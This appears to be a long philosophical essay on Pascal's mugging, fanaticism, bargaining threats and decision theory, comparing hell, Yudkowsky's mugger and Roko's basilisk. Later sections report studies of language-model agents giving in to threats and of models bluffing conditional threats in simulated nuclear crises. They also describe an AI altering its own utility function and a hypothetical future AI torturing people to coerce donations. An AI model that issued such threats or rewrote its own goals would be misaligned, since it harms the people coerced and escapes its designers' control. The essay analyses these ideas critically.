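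Russell keeps stochastic dominance, so he thinks the argument from distant galaxies is unsound as it stands. The argument still works if separability is restricted to gambles with finitely many outcomes, but he doesn't see why anyone should accept the restricted principle while rejecting the general one. Alternatively, the number of happy lives might not be all that matters. If each galaxy can contain only a limited amount of value, separability can be true even though fanaticism is false.

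The Indus Valley argument has a similar problem. It assumes that if, whatever we learned, one option would be no better than another, then it is no better now. Russell proves that this assumption and stochastic dominance together imply that fanaticism is *false*.

Beckstead and Thomas show that fanatics have to value some gambles strangely. One such gamble gives a half chance of one punishment, a quarter chance of a second, an eighth chance of a third, and so on without end. Negative fanaticism guarantees that we can make each punishment so bad that its small chance in the gamble is worse than suffering the previous punishment for certain. For a fanatic, the gamble is then worse than every punishment it could lead to. She would agree to suffer any one of them to avoid it, but if she did take the gamble, she would be relieved by the result whatever it was.

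In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, forthcoming in *Philosophical Studies*, Wilkinson argues that the premises of the Egyptology argument survive objections from Russell and the philosopher Zach Goodsell. That argument is easier to defend than the one about distant galaxies because it adds only a fixed past to each option. Russell himself observes that a fixed past can't combine with the coins the way *X* and *Y* do. Russell doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true, and he thinks every consistent view is very strange.

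A target who is equally unsure may find it hard to stay neutral. Beckstead and Thomas consider a person who divides her credence among several theories of value, each with its own utility scale. If she maximizes expected utility and always follows the theories when they agree, her own scale must be a weighted sum of theirs, with a positive weight on each. If one scale is unbounded, the sum is too, so any credence in a fanatical theory makes her a fanatic. They note that she could avoid this by following only the theory she finds most probable.

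### A million claimants

In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) distinguishes the view that rationality doesn't require us to be fanatics from the stronger view that it forbids us to be, which he calls anti-fanaticism. He argues that the stronger view fails once we state it generally enough.

Most discussions compare a sure thing with a tiny chance of something enormous. In practice, people more often have to decide whether to give something up for a small change in a probability that is already substantial. For example, a vote may very slightly raise a candidate's chance of winning from about 50%. Anyone who dislikes fanaticism about tiny chances will probably also dislike it about small changes in probability, so Tarsney says a thorough anti-fanatic should prefer some sure gains to *any* sufficiently small shift in probability.

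His proof that this leads to trouble is easy to turn into a story about threats. Suppose the target never accepts a day of pain to avoid a one-in-a-million increase in the chance of something worse. A million claimants visit her, each holding a different number in a lottery that will draw exactly one. Each says that unless she accepts a day of pain, she will suffer 1,000,001 days of it if his number is drawn.

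1. Each claimant threatens only a one-in-a-million chance, so she refuses him.
2. Once she has refused them all, the winning number is certain to belong to someone she refused.
3. She therefore suffers 1,000,001 days of pain for certain, when accepting every demand would have cost her 1,000,000.

She prefers each refusal to the payment it replaces, yet she must prefer paying everyone to refusing everyone, so her preferences are circular. To avoid this, Tarsney needs to assume only that rational preferences are not circular, that a better sure outcome is preferable to a worse one, and that any outcome could be worse still.

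The two best-known defences against fanaticism, bounded utility and ignoring the extreme ends of a range of outcomes, don't produce circular preferences, so they are not anti-fanatical in the general sense. They can let someone refuse a demand when the threatened pain would otherwise be almost impossible, but they sometimes tell her to pay for an equally small change in a probability near one half.

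Tarsney recommends a middle position rather than fanaticism. On this view, she may have no preference between paying and refusing, and may then let her past choices guide her later ones. She could turn away 999,999 claimants and pay the last, because by then another refusal would leave her certain to be worse off than if she had paid everyone. Tarsney admits that this might be unreasonable, but he doesn't think it is obviously irrational. His only argument for preferring this position to fanaticism is that fanaticism is so counterintuitive.

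His proof counts against refusing improbable threats by a rule applied to each one separately. It has much less force against a woman who meets one mugger, since refusing him doesn't commit her to refusing the other 999,999.

### The mugger in the pub

Balfour's mugger takes his figure of ten quadrillion future lives from published work on how long the Earth will stay habitable, and he needs neither magic powers nor a number like 3^^^^3. The credences of his victim, Pascal's descendant, imply that giving the mugger a pint would save ten of those lives in expectation.

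The descendant counters that humanity might survive the plague and die out later. He gives this a probability of 99%, and the mugger agrees to divide the benefit by 100. That leaves a tenth of a life, or 2,000 days if a life lasts 20,000 days, though the mugger says 200. Dividing by 100 is too generous to the descendant, because people who lived before the later extinction would count too.

The descendant buys the pint. Balfour's mugger then warns him that he will face the same kind of demand at every moment for the rest of his life, because any choice might affect the future of humanity. If he drives to one shop, he might collide with a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. The descendant replies that the other shop has bright orange packaging, which might put some future leader in an aggressive mood. He proposes treating the two dangers as equal, but the mugger answers that they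 are unlikely to be *exactly* equal, a reply that is always available when the stakes are finite. From now on, the descendant must choose whatever seems least likely to end humanity, even if it is murder.

The result in the dialogue follows from expected utility theory combined with the descendant's other commitments, which he lists at the start: he adds up happiness without limit, cares equally about everyone, doesn't discount the future and isn't averse to risk. The dialogue doesn't show that the theory contradicts itself, and a reader who finds the result absurd could give up one of these commitments and keep the theory.

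The descendant also concedes more than the theory requires. If $2,000 saves a life, as Wilkinson assumes, then spending the price of a pint on bed nets would save roughly a thousandth of a life. With ten quadrillion lives at stake, the pint does more good than the nets only if his credence is above about 1 in 10¹⁹. He said one in a quadrillion, but he made up that figure at the bar, and a figure 100,000 times smaller, which would favour the nets, would have seemed just as natural. He also never considers whether telephoning the brewery would do more for the vaccine than buying the pint.

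Someone who agonized over every route to the shops would have less time and attention for anything that might really protect humanity, and that loss also counts in an expected utility calculation. Shopping normally may well have the higher expected utility, though nobody can prove this without comparing the same tiny probabilities.

### What a fanatic can say to an ordinary mugger

Fanaticism says that for each probability, *some* stake is large enough. It doesn't say that the stake this claimant has named is large enough. Suppose the target counts *t* days of torture as log₁₀(1 + *t*) units of badness, and losing her wallet as equal to one day, which is 0.3 units. This scale has no upper limit, so she is a fanatic. But if a mugger threatens her with 1,000 quadrillion days, she counts that as only 18 units. At a credence of one in 10 quadrillion, her expected loss is less than a hundred-trillionth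 of a wallet, and she refuses. To change her mind, the mugger would need a number of days with about three quadrillion digits. (3^^^3 would be more than enough, so she is still vulnerable to anyone who knows Knuth's notation.)

Fanaticism also holds the probability fixed while the prize or punishment grows. If a target's credence falls fast enough as the mugger raises his threat, the target can agree that for any given credence some stake would justify giving in, yet never meet a mugger who can offer that stake. In the online discussion, one reader suggests that this always happens in practice, though another warns against adopting a prior just to guarantee it. A commenter who appears to be Wilkinson accepts Pascal's Wager in moral cases but thinks, without working out how, that an expected-value maximizer can probably avoid the mugging because a mugger is another agent acting strategically.

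The target may also misjudge her own credence. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), Pascal's friend Arnauld asks him to plan for this before he meets another mugger. Suppose that, given how they look, half of all muggers have a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of being honest and the other half have a 1 in 10²⁰ chance. Pascal can't tell the two groups apart any better than chance, so whatever he guesses, the true probability averages about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Each mugger asks Pascal for his estimate, then offers just enough happy days for his wallet to make the expected return, by that estimate, 1.5 wallets.

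- If Pascal guesses 1 in 10¹⁶, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days. These are really worth about 0.75 of a wallet, so he should refuse.
- If he guesses 1 in 10²⁰, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10²⁰ days. These are really worth more than 7,500 wallets, so he should accept.

Pascal should therefore plan to pay only the muggers who seem less honest. He finds this bizarre, but the mugger has based his offer on Pascal's estimate of his honesty, and a very low estimate is more likely to be too low.

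Russell then lets the errors vary more smoothly. Pascal expects the true probability to be around 10⁻¹⁶, give or take two factors of ten, and expects his estimate to be off by about three factors of ten. Russell reports that Pascal should then divide an estimate of 10⁻¹² by 225, which would protect him from an offer that seems to return 100 times the value of his wallet, but not from one that seems to return 1,000 times. But a direct calculation from the same assumptions gives an average true probability of about 2.6 × 10⁻¹² when the estimate is 10⁻¹², so Pascal should raise his estimate slightly instead of cutting it. The average is this high because the few cases in which the probability is much higher than expected account for most of it. (The average of 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴, for example, is nearly four times the middle figure.) Either correction is finite, so a large enough offer would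 still be worth accepting.

A fanatic has no such answers to a threat of endless torture. Endless torture is worse than any finite amount, so if some finite amount would be bad enough to make her pay at her credence, endless torture would be too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilization of our descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are nearly sure that infinite value is impossible. They could build a utopia, but if they were fanatics they would probably spend almost all their resources looking for infinite value, even as they grew more confident every year that they wouldn't find it. A fanatic threatened with endless torture is in the same position. Evidence against the threat can lower her credence, but she will still pay unless she becomes certain that the threat is false, or unless paying is just as likely to lead to endless torture as refusing.

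## Who gains from the threat, and when to refuse as a policy

A fanatic who pays one claimant may soon hear from others. Most people who make threats want something, and they choose their targets partly by guessing who will give in. A fanatic should therefore also consider what would happen to her if claimants learned that she pays. The calculations so far have mostly left this out, because they treat a threat as something that happens to the target regardless of how she responds to threats.

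### Threats, offers and warnings

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a threat as an announcement that the speaker will harm the target unless she gives something up, when he would otherwise have no interest in harming her. In one of the paper's scenarios, a fraudulent company called ScamCo tells David, a restaurant owner, that unless he buys a listing in its directory, it will spend its own money spreading damaging rumours about him. It has no reason to do that except to make him pay.

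An offer promises a benefit in return for compliance, and someone who declines is no worse off than without the offer. A warning reports a harm that the speaker doesn't control. Yudkowsky's mugger makes a threat, Bostrom's makes an offer and Balfour's gives a warning.

It isn't always clear what counts as a threat. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes two players who will share $100 if they agree on a split and get nothing otherwise. A player who insists on $80 seems close to a blackmailer. A player who asks for $50 seems reasonable, and so does a barista who won't sell a latte for less than $3.95. The definition above doesn't count the barista as making a threat, since a barista has no wish to give coffee away. But it doesn't distinguish the two players, because each would lose money by rejecting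 a slightly lower share and would do so only to get more. The difference is that $50 is fair, so anyone who resolves never to give in to threats also needs a view about what is fair.

### Would the claimant carry it out?

In game theory, a threat is credible if whoever made it would still want to carry it out after a refusal. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that threatens to punish Alice unless she is nice to it. Once she has been mean, punishing her would use resources and couldn't change what she did. If she foresees this, she will ignore the threat. Yudkowsky's mugger is in the same position once his target has kept her $5, because killing 3^^^^3 people won't get him the money.

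Promises have the same problem. Once Bostrom's mugger has the wallet, he gains nothing by creating the happy days he promised. Pascal allowed for this, but only divided his credence by ten.

An ordinary blackmailer can gain from carrying out a threat because it builds his reputation. If ScamCo ruins David, other restaurant owners will be more likely to pay. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports something similar among AI language models playing against one another in simulated nuclear crises. The models judged a threat's credibility by whether the opponent had shown it was willing to act. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 made 241 conditional threats, seven times as many as Anthropic's Claude, and its actions matched its threats less closely than Claude's did. Its opponents noticed the mismatch, but its threats still led to de-escalation almost as often as Claude's (27% of the time, against 29%).

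A punishment that nobody sees can't build a reputation. If the torture happens after death or outside our universe, the next target won't learn of it, so it can't make her more likely to pay. A claimant who wants people to fear him can say that he tortured the last person who refused, whether or not he did.

The claimant might have other reasons to inflict the punishment. He might be cruel, hate to break his word, or care about his reputation with other powerful beings who might be watching. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI that expects to meet its peers might consider what they would infer from its treatment of life on Earth. The claimant might also have made himself vengeful to make his threats believable, but this would help him only if his targets could see that he had done it, and they can't inspect his mind.

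Suppose these considerations leave a one in 1,000 chance that a genuine Operator would carry out his threat. The target's expected loss from refusing is then a thousandth of what it would be if the Operator were certain to carry it out. The Operator can make up the difference by threatening to harm a thousand times as many people.

### The economics of bluffing

If a claimant with no powers spends 1 cent to send each threat and demands $5, he breaks even when 1 target in 500 pays.

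| Share of targets who pay | Income from 10,000 bluffs | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $500 | $100 | $400 |
| 1 in 500 | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $50 | $100 | −$50 |

A threat of eternal torture is as easy to make as a threat to break a window. If the larger threat persuades more people, frauds will use it. They will also send more threats wherever people tend to pay, so a target there has more reason to think any particular threat is a bluff.

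If fewer than 1 target in 500 pays, people who bluff for money will lose money and should eventually stop. One woman can't make that happen alone. If frauds choose their targets at random, her refusal saves her $5 but barely changes their income. If they know that she never pays, they can save the cent that a threat costs them by leaving her alone, so she benefits from making her policy public. Jokers and people with delusions may still threaten her.

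Paying a mugger encourages more demands. A commenter on the online post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* warns that if you give a mugger $10, anyone in the world can take another $10 with the same argument, as often as they like. Another commenter estimates that if each payment has a one in a quadrillion chance of success, even someone with all the money in the world would have a 94% chance of running out before receiving a reward.

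*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* says that people generally consider an agent irrational if it can be exploited this way, and call it a "money pump". In decision theory, the term usually describes someone who pays for a series of trades that leaves her where she started. A fanatic can reply that each payment buys her a tiny chance of escaping something terrible. Future demands also add only a finite cost. If paying $5 today leads to 1,000 more demands for $5, and she meets them all, she pays $5,005 in total, and the claimant needs a stake 1,001 times as large to justify it.

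She might also reason that with $100 she can pay only 20 claimants, so she should wait for the most convincing ones. That is a good reason to turn away the first mugger she meets, but not to keep the $100 forever.

### Deciding before the threat arrives

Ordinary blackmail shows why a policy can be better than deciding case by case. Suppose a blackmailer can do $1,000 of damage and demands $100. He tries to threaten only people who will pay, and he judges each person correctly 99% of the time. If someone refuses, he does the damage.

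- A person who would pay has a 99% chance of receiving a threat, so her expected loss is $99.
- A person who would refuse has a 1% chance of receiving one, so her expected loss is $10.

It is therefore better to be someone who refuses. But once the threat has arrived, refusing costs $1,000 and paying costs only $100.

Causal decision theory evaluates an act by its effects. Refusing can't undo a threat that the blackmailer has already made, so a causal decision theorist pays. But she can see in advance that she would do better if she were known to refuse, so she would sign a contract that fines her $2,000 for paying blackmail, as long as blackmailers could read it.

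Updateless decision theory evaluates policies instead. Under this theory, she follows the policy she would have chosen before she knew whether she would receive a threat. She would have chosen to refuse, so she refuses without needing a contract. One time in a hundred, the blackmailer misjudges her and she loses $1,000.

This doesn't settle the matter when the stakes are enormous, because updateless decision theory still multiplies them by their probabilities. If the blackmailer could do more than $9,900 of damage, the 1% risk would cost a refuser more than $99 in expectation, and the best policy would be to pay. Yudkowsky's mugger threatens vastly more harm than that. Even if a reputation for refusing makes a real threat from him much less likely, the remaining chance could still make paying the better policy.

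Payers face a similar danger, since a claimant might demand more than they have. Suppose a being with real powers has a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of threatening someone known for paying and a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of threatening someone known for refusing, and that it tortures everyone it threatens who doesn't pay. If 1% of the payers it threatens can't meet its demands, a payer's chance of torture is 10⁻¹⁷, ten times a refuser's, and making the torture worse strengthens the case for refusing. But if only 1 in 10,000 can't meet them, a payer's chance is 10⁻¹⁹, a tenth of a refuser's, and paying is the better policy if the torture is bad enough. Nobody could estimate these figures, so the target has the same difficulty as with opposite threats.

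The claimant can also adopt a policy. Miller and colleagues note that in the game with $100 to share, two players who have both made themselves unwilling to accept less than $80 get nothing. Likewise, if the claimant has bound himself to torture everyone who refuses, and the target has bound herself to refuse, he will torture her. Her policy helps only if he learns of it before he commits himself, and if he cares about getting paid.

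### Refusing threats but accepting offers

*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* claims that the threat version of the mugging disappears if a person commits in advance to ignoring all blackmail and accepting only trades that benefit both sides. The post says this commitment doesn't help with Bostrom's version, in which the mugger offers a reward.

The post is right about Bostrom's version. A reputation for refusing threats may discourage people from making them, which leaves the target better off. But a reputation for refusing offers might discourage a genuine Operator from making one, and Pascal would then miss out on 1,000 quadrillion happy days. If the offer is real, both of them gain a great deal from the trade, so under a rule of accepting such trades, he should consider it. But frauds gain as much from a false promise as from a false threat. Pascal can keep them away by refusing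 both, but he still has to show that this is worth giving up a tiny chance of an immense reward.

The post is too optimistic about the threat version, because the remaining chance of meeting a real threat still counts. A claimant can also recast his threat as an offer of help. Yudkowsky's mugger could say that a rival is about to kill the 3^^^^3 people, and that he will prevent it for $5. A target who has sworn only to ignore blackmail would still have to decide how to respond.

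A commenter in *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* points out that the problem can also arise without a mugger. A policy of refusing threats can't help in that case, because there is nobody to deter.

### Gods who judge and preachers who warn

A god who punishes sinners because they deserve it would do so even if this frightened nobody into behaving better, so by Oesterheld and colleagues' definition he isn't making a threat. He doesn't need a reputation, so he would punish them even though nobody alive will see it. Knowing that someone has a policy of refusing wouldn't deter him, because he isn't bargaining.

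A god might have announced hell only to improve people's behaviour. But once the last human had died, punishing people would improve nobody's behaviour, so he would have no reason to carry out the threat unless he also cared about keeping his word. Many believers hold that God can't lie, which would make the threat credible.

A preacher who believes in hell is giving a warning. If he is right, a policy of ignoring him doesn't make hell any less likely, just as ignoring a doctor doesn't prevent disease.

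Someone who refuses every threat will also refuse a robber with a loaded gun. A more sensible policy is to refuse only those who offer no evidence that they can do what they say. The robber can show her the gun, and an Operator who wanted her money would also gain by giving a demonstration, since he gets paid only if she believes him. This policy makes bluffing without evidence unprofitable and still allows her to pay a real extortionist. It doesn't help with a being that wants her to obey without proof rather than hand over $5.

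### Machines as targets

Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to maximize expected utility would give in to the mugger. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI whose utility depends only on the number of paperclips in the universe. Someone who claims to control the universe threatens to eradicate paperclips unless the AI gives him a small amount of its resources. They suggest that a credence of 10⁻¹² in the threat would be enough to make the AI give in. The AI might want to protect itself by changing its utility function so that giving in to such threats no longer maximized expected utility.

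They argue that this kind of change makes sense against ordinary blackmail. If the AI gives itself an enormous loss of utility for ever giving in, and others can see that it has, blackmailers will probably leave it alone. It would have to define blackmail carefully, or it might also be unable to buy off some of its enemies.

The proposal is less convincing for Pascal's mugging. Miller and colleagues say that a rational AI should change its utility function only if it expects to do better by its current one. But its current function makes it treat a 10⁻¹² chance of losing all paperclips as more important than a few resources. Making itself immune would mean accepting that chance, so it would reject the change for the same reason it would pay the mugger, unless immunity made a real attack sufficiently less likely. Its designers can avoid this problem by building in a limit on utility or a rule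 against paying from the start.

Another approach is to make threats less harmful when someone carries them out. Oesterheld and colleagues studied surrogate goals, which give an AI a second thing to protect that its owner doesn't care about. For example, Bob might tell his AI to be as concerned about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending $100 on advertisements attacking his business. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way, and if the AI refuses and she burns it, Bob isn't harmed. This only works if Alice can trust that the AI has the second goal and is willing to target it, which a god or an Operator may not be.

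To test the idea, they wrote 101 scenarios like the one about ScamCo and sampled each model's answer 20 times per scenario. In preliminary tests, some models seemed never to give in to threats. Others gave in even to pointless ones, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, and strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers suggest this is because, in the models' training text, someone who makes an odd threat usually has a reason to think it will work. They then added instructions to make the models' behaviour more varied and to discourage them from giving in to pointless threats, so the main results don't show how the models would respond without those instructions. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old, and the stakes were ordinary business losses.

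In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026), Huang, Chen and colleagues tested unlimited stakes, though without a threat. They asked 28 language models for the most they would pay to play the St Petersburg game, with prizes of $2, $4, $8 and so on. They asked each model 30 times, at a setting that allows some randomness, and took its median answer. Although the game has infinite expected value, 26 models gave finite bids, and the median across models was $10. With randomness set to zero, 25 gave finite bids, and the median was $20.

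These bids look like human caution, but the models behaved differently when the researchers capped the game at 20 tosses, making it worth exactly $21. In that version, 26 of the 28 models bid in line with that figure at the first setting. So at least a dozen must have offered more for the capped game than for the original, although the original is better. Their low bids in the original game are therefore weak evidence that they would refuse a mugger who, like Bostrom's, does the arithmetic for them.

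## Gods and advanced AIs under the same test

A warning about a vengeful god and a warning about a vengeful machine can have the same form, yet people seldom treat them alike. Someone who dismisses hell may still fear a future computer because it sounds scientific, while someone who fears hell may find the computer absurd because nobody taught her about it as a child. Both reactions violate the parity principle, which holds that threats with the same stake, evidence and openness to test deserve the same weight, whoever is supposed to inflict the punishment.

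"Evidence" here includes background knowledge, so the principle doesn't imply that gods and AIs are equally probable. A person may give two threats different weights if she can name a difference between them that justifies it. A resemblance to religion isn't such a difference. The anthropologist Beth Singler's article *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* treats the best-known AI threat as implicit religion, meaning a commitment that takes a religious form. That may explain why the threat preoccupies some people, but it doesn't affect whether the threat is real.

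### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a user called Roko published the threat on LessWrong, the community blog that Yudkowsky founded. LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* quotes the central passage. Roko imagined that a superintelligent AI would one day take control of the world and do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. The AI would do more good the sooner it existed, so Roko suggested that it might have committed itself to punishing people who had known about the dangers to humanity's survival but hadn't given all their disposable income to reducing them. People who expected the punishment would give more. The idea is named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because hearing the argument supposedly put a person in danger.

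Roko concluded that nobody should ever build an AI of this kind, and he wasn't collecting money. The demand he described also isn't small, so the basilisk doesn't satisfy one premise of the usual argument from enormous stakes, that the target would give up little by complying.

Roko thought a future machine could influence people in its past. His reason came from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $10, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, he gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so causal decision theory recommends it. But someone who plays against an exact copy of herself knows that they will both make the same choice, so she can expect $10 from cooperating and $1 from defecting. Yudkowsky had proposed timeless decision theory, which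 lets two players cooperate if both use it and both know this.

Roko saw that similar reasoning might support blackmail. Suppose Alice knows the complete program of Bob, an AI that somebody will build after her time. Bob is programmed to treat her well if she left him a large sum of money and badly if she didn't. Bob can't affect the past, but Alice can read what he will do, so she has a reason to leave him the money. If Bob used causal decision theory, she would see in his program that he wouldn't waste resources punishing her.

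The basilisk needs a good deal more than this to be a danger to anyone:

1. *Somebody builds the AI, and it wants to have existed sooner.* People may never build it, and they can choose not to. A commenter on LessWrong's page points out that the basilisk can't exist unless humans cooperate to create it.
2. *The AI is willing to torture.* Roko thought that a utilitarian AI would be, though he called the punishment unjust. Yudkowsky objected that torture and blackmail are contrary to the human values the AI is meant to follow. Another wiki article, also called *Roko's basilisk*, quotes him as saying that if he expected this of some design, he would build a different AI.
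3. *The AI gains something by carrying out the punishment.* LessWrong's users objected at the time that it wouldn't, just as Yudkowsky's mugger gains nothing by killing anyone once his target has refused. Yudkowsky agrees that this is the most obvious obstacle, but he doesn't rest everything on it, because theories that recommend cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma also call it into question.
4. *The target can predict the AI accurately.* If she can't, the AI does best to let her believe in the punishment and save itself the expense. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, including him, had the knowledge to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried.
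5. *The target would give in.* As with ordinary blackmail, a policy of refusing may keep the threat away. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), an agent named Fiona follows such a policy even with the blackmail letter in her hand.
6. *The AI can reach her.* If she has died, it would have to recreate her from whatever records remain, and she would have to care about the copy as she cares about herself.
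7. *No other AI is as likely to punish her for helping.* One that was built to prevent the basilisk might take revenge on its donors.

The requirement for accurate prediction is especially hard to meet. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) discusses "retro blackmail", in which a researcher decides whether to blackmail an intelligent machine by predicting how it will behave. The researcher can do this only because the puzzle includes a copy of the machine's original source code. Someone trying to predict a future AI would also need its code, but nobody has the code of an AI that doesn't exist yet.

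Yudkowsky's first response gave the argument far more publicity than it would otherwise have had. He called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the topic for several years. He told readers in a comment not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive, though he doubted that anybody knew enough to do so. Roko had mentioned that someone at the research institute where Yudkowsky worked was having terrible nightmares about the idea. Outsiders took the ban as proof that LessWrong's users believed the argument, although most commenters had rejected it.

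Yudkowsky later explained that he had never thought Roko was right. He feared that some other version of the idea might work and saw no benefit to anyone in knowing about it, so he considered the probability irrelevant. If so, he would have deleted the post whether he thought the threat likely or absurd, and the deletion is hardly any evidence that the threat is real. *Roko's basilisk* reports that he has since called the deletion "a huge mistake".

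### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* describes a threat that is much harder to ignore. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable battlestation on the moon when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. The Force writes that it has made a duplicate of Dr. Evil and put the duplicate in a replica of the battlestation, where he is having exactly the same experiences as Dr. Evil, including reading this message. If the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise, it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false or misleading messages.

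Dr. Evil doesn't care what happens to duplicates, but he can't tell whether he is one. Elga argues that he should give a credence of one half to being a duplicate, and therefore surrender.

The argument for one half uses a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him whichever way it lands. When he wakes, he doesn't know how the coin landed or whether he is Al or the duplicate. Elga makes three claims about his credence in heads:

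1. It should be 10%.
2. If he learned that he was Al, it should still be 10%, because the coin made no difference to the duplication.
3. If he learned that he was either Al after heads or the duplicate after tails, it should still be 10%.

The second claim implies that "Al after tails" is nine times as probable as "Al after heads", and the third implies that "the duplicate after tails" is too. The two possibilities with tails are therefore equally probable, at 45% each. "Al after heads" is a ninth of that, or 5%, which leaves 5% for "the duplicate after heads". His total credence that he is Al is 50%.

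The third claim is the controversial one. Elga defends it with a variant in which the researchers let only Al wake up after heads and only the duplicate after tails. Whoever wakes up knew that someone would have these experiences however the coin landed, so he has learned nothing about the coin. Elga adds that he shouldn't trust his memories of being Al as evidence for heads, since the duplicate would have them too. In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) rejects the principle behind Elga's answer. He argues that it confuses risk (roughly, when the chances are known) with uncertainty (when they aren't), and that it leads to incoherent views in some paradoxical cases.

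If Elga is right, the Force doesn't need to threaten an astronomical amount of suffering, because a 50% chance of ordinary torture is bad enough. That probability depends on a duplicate who already exists and a perfect record of honesty, and the basilisk has neither.

One version of the basilisk is meant to put the reader in Dr. Evil's predicament. *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, a LessWrong discussion, suggests that a person who wonders whether to help create such a tormentor may already be a simulated copy, made to be punished if she answers no. But Elga's principle applies only to people in indistinguishable situations in the same world. He calls it absurd to give equal credence to every situation that would feel the same, such as being a brain in a vat. Suppose a reader has a credence of one in a billion that anyone has made copies of her. She can use the principle only to divide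 that one in a billion between being the original and being a copy. If there is one copy, she gives half of it to being the copy, and if there are a million, she gives nearly all of it. So increasing the number of copies beyond one can at most double her credence that she is a copy.

Elga is uneasy about his own conclusion because Dr. Evil could have prepared for the message. Suppose he had installed 300 brains in vats on his battlestation, each with his experiences and each facing torture if it surrendered. He would then be one of 302 indistinguishable people. Refusing would give him a 1 in 302 chance of torture and surrendering a 300 in 302 chance, so he should refuse. The Force could respond with thousands of brains and Dr. Evil with millions, and Elga dislikes the idea that the fate of the Earth might depend on a "brain race". Unlike rival gods, which anyone can invent, these opposing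 threats count only because somebody has built the brains.

### Hell, the mugger and the basilisk compared

| | Eternal hell | Yudkowsky's mugger | Roko's basilisk |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the punishment would happen | God punishes the target after death | A man with powers from outside the Matrix kills simulated people | A future AI tortures the target or a copy of her |
| Source of the claim | Scripture, tradition and reports of revelation | The mugger's word | An argument in a blog post |
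| Possible evidence now | Miracles, religious experience, historical testimony | A demonstration of the powers | Tests of whether AIs punish when it gains them nothing |
| Rival claims | Gods who punish this belief | Beings who punish payment | AIs that punish the basilisk's helpers |
| Size of the stake | Infinite | Finite but astronomical | Finite, if known physics is right |

The basilisk's stake is finite because any machine has limited physical resources. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations since the Big Bang. If simulating one second of a person's life takes 10¹⁵ operations, a year takes about 3 × 10²². A computer that had used everything in the observable universe since the Big Bang could then have simulated about 3 × 10⁹⁷ years of torture.

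Because of this limit, the basilisk's advocate can't keep adding arrows as Yudkowsky's mugger can, but the limit is far too high to protect most people. Even with a credence of one in 10 quadrillion, the expected loss would be 3 × 10⁸¹ years of torture.

Lloyd's figure covers only the past, and a machine with a longer future might do more. If the universe has the structure that Dyson's Wager requires, the machine might even run for ever. Someone could also say that known physics is wrong, much as the claimant in Miller and colleagues' paperclip example says that he controls an infinitely large universe. But an advocate who rejects known physics can no longer claim that the basilisk is more scientific than the mugger.

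### Two letters

Suppose a woman receives two letters. One says that unless she sends $100 to a temple, a god will torment her for a trillion years after she dies. The other says that unless she sends $100 to a laboratory, a future AI will recreate her after she dies and torment her for a trillion years. Neither letter offers any evidence. She thinks each part of one story, if the earlier parts are true, is as likely as the matching part of the other story would be if its earlier parts were true.

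| The god's letter | The AI's letter | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| A god exists | People will build an AI powerful enough | 1 in 10 |
| It can make her suffer after death | It can recreate her | 1 in 10 |
| It cares whether she sends this $100 | It cares whether she sends this $100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| It would punish her for keeping the money | It would punish her for keeping the money | 1 in 100 |

Multiplying these gives a credence of one in 10 million, or 10⁻⁷, for each threat. She also thinks that a being of either kind might punish her in the same way *for* paying, and gives that a credence of 9 × 10⁻⁸. In both cases, her chance of torment is therefore 10⁻⁸ higher if she refuses than if she pays.

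- If she sets no limit on how bad a punishment can count as being, refusing costs her 10⁻⁸ × 10¹² = 10,000 years of torment in expectation, and she should pay both.
- If no punishment can be more than a million times as bad as losing $100, refusing costs her at most 10⁻⁸ × 1,000,000 × $100 = $1, and she should refuse both.
- If she ignores probabilities below Buffon's 1 in 10,000, she refuses both. Monton's much lower threshold doesn't let her ignore either.

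A policy of refusing unsupported demands would also treat the letters alike, since anyone can post either of them for the price of a stamp. None of these rules depends on whether the punisher is a god or a machine. (If the first letter had threatened torment without end, the stakes would differ, and a woman who sets no limit could treat the letters differently.)

### Evidence for the being and evidence for the threat

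The credences in the table could be wrong, and better evidence might justify giving the two letters different credences. Theists cite religious experiences, miracles and arguments for God's existence. People who worry about AI can point out that AI systems exist and have improved very quickly, and that researchers measure what these systems can do.

Most of this evidence bears on the first line of the table. Suppose the woman follows the progress of AI and raises her credence that someone will build a sufficiently powerful system from 1 in 10 to 9 in 10. The AI's threat becomes nine times as probable, but so does the opposite threat, since an AI that punishes payment would also have to be built. With the limit on badness, refusing now costs her $9 instead of $1. Complete certainty would raise that only to $10, so she should still keep her $100. An argument that made her equally confident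 that a god exists would have the same effect on the other letter.

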